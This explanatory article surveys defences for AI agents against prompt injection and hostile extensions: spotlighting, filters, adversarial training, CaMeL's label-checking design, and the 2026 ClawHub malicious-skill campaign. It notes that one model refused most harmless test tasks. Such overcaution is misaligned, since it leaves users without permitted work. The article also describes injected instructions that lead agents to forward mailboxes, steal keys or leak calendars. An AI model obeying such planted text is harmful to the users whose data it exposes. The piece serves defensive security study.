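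## Trusted sources for agents: labelled text, signed tools and skill stores, 2025–2026

Sandboxes and approval checks limit what an agent can do, whatever it has read. Office's 2022 macro block instead depended on where a file came from. Researchers and vendors have tried to protect agents similarly, by checking the origin of the text agents read and the packages that extend them.

### Marking text from outside

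The Mark of the Web works because ordinary software reads it. Windows stores the mark outside the document's contents, so nothing a stranger writes in the document can change how Office treats the file. An agent's software could apply a similar label, since it fetches the web page or opens the email itself. But the label usually goes into the language model in the same text as the page or email, so the model may ignore it.

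*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by where they act. Developers can train the model to resist instructions in outside text, mark or filter the text before the model reads it, or restrict the agent with ordinary code outside the model.

Marking outside text takes the least effort of these defences. In *spotlighting*, the software puts markers around the text, or encodes it, to help the model identify its source. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the user's words come last.

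Neither spotlighting nor sandwiching holds up against a persistent attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested both with a program that kept searching for better attacks, and the program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The model has to interpret the markers along with the attacker's words, so the attacker can look for words that outweigh the markers.

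### Training the model

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that early defences looked better than they were because their developers had mostly tested them on a fixed set of handwritten attacks. A model trained on such a set may likewise learn to resist those attacks and still follow a new one in the same situation. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of attacks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker.

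Companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. The table gives figures from 2026 cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder reported those for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

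| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions in outside content | 3.77% |
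| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0.21% |

The companies used different attacks, so readers cannot use the table to rank their models. OpenAI's attack success rate fell to about an eighteenth from one model to the next, but OpenAI trained and tested Astra against GPT-Red, so Astra may do worse against attackers who work differently. The true rate for Opus 5 may also be above zero. If it were 2%, 129 independent trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time.

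Against Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% after 200. If the attempts were independent, eight would be enough to reach 79%, and 200 would almost always succeed. Attempts therefore evidently kept failing on some targets and succeeded quickly on others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without extra safeguards.

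Even a very low success rate matters when attacks cost almost nothing. At a rate of 0.21%, an attacker who sent attacks as good as GPT-Red's to 100,000 mail assistants would succeed about 210 times. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

### Filters

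A filter checks outside text for injected instructions before the agent's model reads it. One design, DataFilter, gives a separate model the user's request and the outside text, and has it remove hostile instructions while keeping the content needed for the task.

Such filters can do very well on the AgentDojo test, where *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a simple one matched or exceeded the security of more elaborate defences at a lower cost. But a test with fixed attacks can overstate security. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks based on AgentDojo's against GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They caution that this may reflect the attacks in the test, because adaptive attackers in a large competition had some success against every leading model it covered.

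*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares non-adaptive and adaptive attackers. The non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses one fixed page. The adaptive attacker gets up to ten attempts against the defended agent, revises the page after each one, and can sometimes read the defence's explanation of why it blocked the last attempt. The paper also summarizes earlier work in which adaptive attackers defeated 12 defences in one study and all eight in another.

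Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, since an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. This argument is right for an agent whose only protection is a filter. Virus scanners also miss things, but people still run them because they stop most viruses in circulation. A filter that rarely misses is worth having on an agent confined to one project folder, but it is a poor reason to let an agent move money unsupervised.

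### CaMeL: checking labels outside the model

CaMeL relies on ordinary code instead of a model's judgement. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind based it on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a *privileged* model, which plans the task and never sees outside text, and a *quarantined* model, which reads outside text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

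1. The privileged model reads only the request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it opens the notes, it labels their contents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a label records where a value came from and who may read it.
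3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The reply must have the form of an email address, and it keeps the label of the notes.
4. The interpreter gets the document's name in the same way and fetches the document.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the action and the labels and then allows or refuses it. The policy might allow the message only if the recipient is already entitled to read the document. Otherwise the software can ask the user.

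If a stranger adds a line to the notes telling assistants to forward the user's whole mailbox, the line never reaches the privileged model, so the program doesn't change. The line may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that model cannot send mail.

A cleverer stranger could replace Bob's address with another one. The program would then run as planned but send the document to the wrong person. Willison acknowledges that his original design did not prevent this. CaMeL's policy can catch it because the address came from the notes and its owner has no right to the document.

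CaMeL's labels are much more like the Mark of the Web than spotlighting is, because they are stored outside the text and software checks them. The CaMeL paper calls them capabilities, though they are tags on data, not the unforgeable references Hardy proposed for the compiler.

### What CaMeL costs

In its developers' own test, CaMeL completed only slightly fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several cooperating agents, and measured task completion when nobody was attacking.

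| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, leaving out refused tasks | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks though they were harmless, perhaps because the test resembles an attack, so its row covers only the other 45. Stronger models generally lost less, which suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning.

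But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their table doesn't show how many tasks are lost when policies are on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halved the number of banking tasks completed but blocked every attack. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a harsher trade-off for an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw is a competing design, and the adaptation may have hurt CaMeL's performance, so 29 is probably an underestimate.

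CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* measured about 2.8 times as much model input and 2.7 times as much output on a typical task. The original design needed clearly defined tools, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. For these agents, the privileged model has to write long plans that cover everything it might encounter. A set of 17 tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $11.57 with an added consistency check.

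Most of the task failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because the agent planned before reading. An ordinary agent that reads in the meeting notes that Bob wants the revised version, which Anna has, can decide to write to Anna. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. Adding steps in response to a document is useful, but attackers want agents to do the same thing, so an agent that is prevented from doing it will fail some tasks.

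Designers can recover part of the loss. Garby and colleagues built an agent that, with its label checks on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both through outside data that the plan had explicitly marked as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks a plan before the agent takes any action. If a step needs somebody's approval and the plan never requests it, the agent can repair the plan at the start instead of failing near the end.

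### Where labels fail

A label can get lost, as the Mark of the Web did when a file came inside a disk image. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same problem in cooperating agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent read a database and included what it found in a request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as its user's words, including a stranger's instruction from the database. Across all models, 0.2% of attacks succeeded this way. The rate fell to zero after the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, with the labels attached.

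Tracking can also miss information that leaks without being copied. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program changes a value unless a secret bank balance is high. CaMeL labels the value as secret if it changes but not if it stays the same, even though an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote their own system in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that its labels cover such cases.

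Labels don't help when the user asks the agent to obey the document. One AgentDojo task is to read a file and do exactly what it says. If an attacker has rewritten the file, the agent can either follow the attacker or refuse the user's request. CaMeL also cannot prevent a hostile page from distorting a summary of it, because the summary has to depend on the page's text.

Somebody also has to write the policies. CaMeL's developers name this as a limitation, and Willison, with two decades in application security, doubts that ordinary users can do it well. Strict policies will make the agent keep asking the user to approve exceptions, which brings back the problem of habituation. CaMeL is therefore most promising for companies with a limited set of tasks, where an expert can write the policies once for everyone.

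### Hostile skills on ClawHub

An agent can also get its instructions from a package the user installed on purpose. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, which can run code with the agent's full permissions, according to *SoK* (2026). Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills at its launch in January 2026 and 50,000 by April.

At first, publishers needed only a file of instructions and a GitHub account more than a week old to put a skill on ClawHub, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities, and SoK reports that it launched without signing or automated scanning.

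Within weeks, attackers were uploading hostile skills. On 1 February, Koi Security disclosed a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. Once installed, the skills directed agents to find and send out passwords and keys, or installed programs that stole them. By 5 February, Antiy CERT had linked at least 1,184 hostile skills to twelve accounts. Tencent puts the damage at 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency.

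Several teams then counted hostile skills. The figures in the first two rows below come from *ASTELD* (2026), the third from the security company Snyk, and the fourth from *ClawdPwned*, a separate research audit.

| Audit | Skills examined | Hostile skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security's first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| A later, larger scan | Over 10,700 | At least 824 | About 8% |
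| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 judged likely | 1.9% |

The shares differ partly because the teams counted different things. Snyk included only skills that a person had confirmed as hostile, and its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), says the team lacked time to review everything its scanner had flagged. Snyk's count is therefore too low, though Snyk also counted renamed copies of the same skill separately, which raises the total.

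A few attackers were also responsible for much of the total, and one account had published 677 of the 1,184 skills that Antiy CERT identified. The 12% share therefore does not mean that 12% of publishers were hostile, but it still matters to someone who picks a skill from a search page.

Snyk also found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills, or 37%. The issues include things a legitimate skill may need, such as access to a bank account, so this is not a count of malware.

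### Scanning instructions

A virus scanner looks for known hostile files or suspicious code, but a harmful skill may contain neither. For example, a skill for tidying up a project might tell the agent to send the project's settings file to a support address if something goes wrong. A careless developer could have written that instruction, or a thief who wanted the passwords in the file. ASTELD concludes that conventional code scanning is fundamentally insufficient for such packages. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) argues that reviewers must consider what a skill is for, what it discloses to the user, what authority it has and where it sends data.

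In February, ClawHub started scanning skills with VirusTotal, which also has a language model examine what each skill does. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet". The marketplace later added a second scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number for a marketplace of that size, but Unit 42 may have missed others.

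Scanners can disagree about the same skill, so combining them doesn't settle every case. *ClawHub Security Signals* points out that estimates of how common hostile skills are rest on the assumption that one scanner is reliable. Some scanners are skills, so a user can have an agent audit its own packages. The scanner then has the same authority as the skills it checks, and its model reads text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

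### What the MCP registry verifies

The MCP Registry, the official directory of MCP servers, stores a description of each server and where to get it, but not the program itself. According to its documentation, the registry checks who controls a name and relies on others to scan the code.

According to the registry's README on pkg.go.dev, a publisher must log in to GitHub as domdomegg to use a name beginning with io.github.domdomegg. To use a name based on a website's domain, the publisher must prove that they control that domain. The registry also checks that the publisher owns certain packages an entry refers to.

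These checks stop a stranger from publishing under a company's exact name, but SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* reports that lookalike names remain a problem. The registry also establishes only that a publisher controls an account or a domain, whereas VeriSign tried to establish a publisher's legal identity for Authenticode. A thief who takes over the account can also publish under the company's name, much as Cyberhaven's attackers gained the ability to publish its extension.

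### What a signature proves about instructions

A signature on a skill would prove only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, which is all Authenticode proved about an ActiveX control. Instructions for a model add other difficulties.

A signature fixes the wording of a text, but an agent can still act on it differently if the model changes or if a hostile web page is also in the model's input. A compiled program's behavior also depends on its input, but an engineer can examine how the program handles each kind of input, which nobody can yet do reliably for a paragraph of English.

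A signed skill can also refer to text outside its package. It might, for example, tell the agent to follow the latest steps on the publisher's support page. Whoever controls that page can then give the agent new instructions without changing the signed file. Google banned remote code from Chrome extensions for a similar reason, but a store cannot easily ban references to web pages from a skill designed to look things up.

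MCP tools have this problem even without a link. A server describes each of its tools in ordinary language, and the agent's software puts those descriptions in the model's input. Suppose a user approves a weather tool, and a month later the server adds an instruction to the tool's description to include the user's calendar in every request. If the server runs on the publisher's computers, no file on the user's computer has changed.

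The *Non-Human & AI Identity Journal* lists unannounced changes to tool descriptions among the risks of a poorly controlled registry, and recommends change logs and policy checks at publication. The agent's software could also keep a fingerprint of the approved description and ask the user to approve it again when it changes. This would catch the new sentence about the calendar, though frequent harmless edits would soon make people approve changes without reading them. A server could still avoid the check by putting the instruction in the forecast instead of the description.

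### Review, signing, removal and pinned versions

Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a package. The registry entries for some MCP servers can identify the program by its *digest*, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A version number is weaker because a publisher may be able to reuse it for different contents later.

| Measure | Package hostile from the start | Hostile update | Change on the publisher's server |
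|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Catches some | Catches some, if the store reviews updates | Misses it |
| Signature | Shows which key signed it | Blocks an outsider without the key, but not a new owner | Misses it |
| Removal | Helps once somebody notices | Helps once somebody notices | Helps if agents stop connecting |
| Pinned version | No help | Blocks it until the user moves to the new version | Misses it |

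Of these measures, pinning protects best against the kind of sold and stolen extensions that harmed Chrome users. It works even if nobody recognizes the attack, but it also delays security fixes. None of the measures deals well with a change on the publisher's server, so limits on the agent's authority matter more for remote tools than for installed ones.

### Open publication or a gatekeeper

The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive". The registry removes illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but does not judge quality. Other directories can build on its entries and add their own checks and ratings.

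There is a good case for letting people publish tools without a company's approval. Someone who writes a small tool can share it easily, and a company that controls the only store may reject a useful tool by mistake or because the tool competes with its own products. Reviewers would also have struggled with the tens of thousands of skills that people added to ClawHub in three months. Even Google, with its resources, took most of a year to remove a typical hostile extension.

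ClawHub's early rules let attackers publish malicious skills with almost no effort, and even crude limits would have made this harder. If ClawHub had limited each new account to five skills, the attackers' twelve accounts could have published only 60 instead of 1,184. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but they would have had to prepare each one and wait a week before using it.

A registry can also accept nearly everything while agents, by default, install only from a reviewed list. Chrome made a comparable distinction in 2014, when it confined ordinary Windows users to its store but let developers load their own extensions. Users who wanted an unreviewed tool could change the setting, but attackers would try to talk them into changing it, as they once talked users into enabling macros. The default therefore works best if the agent cannot change it and unreviewed skills start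 without access to the user's files and accounts.
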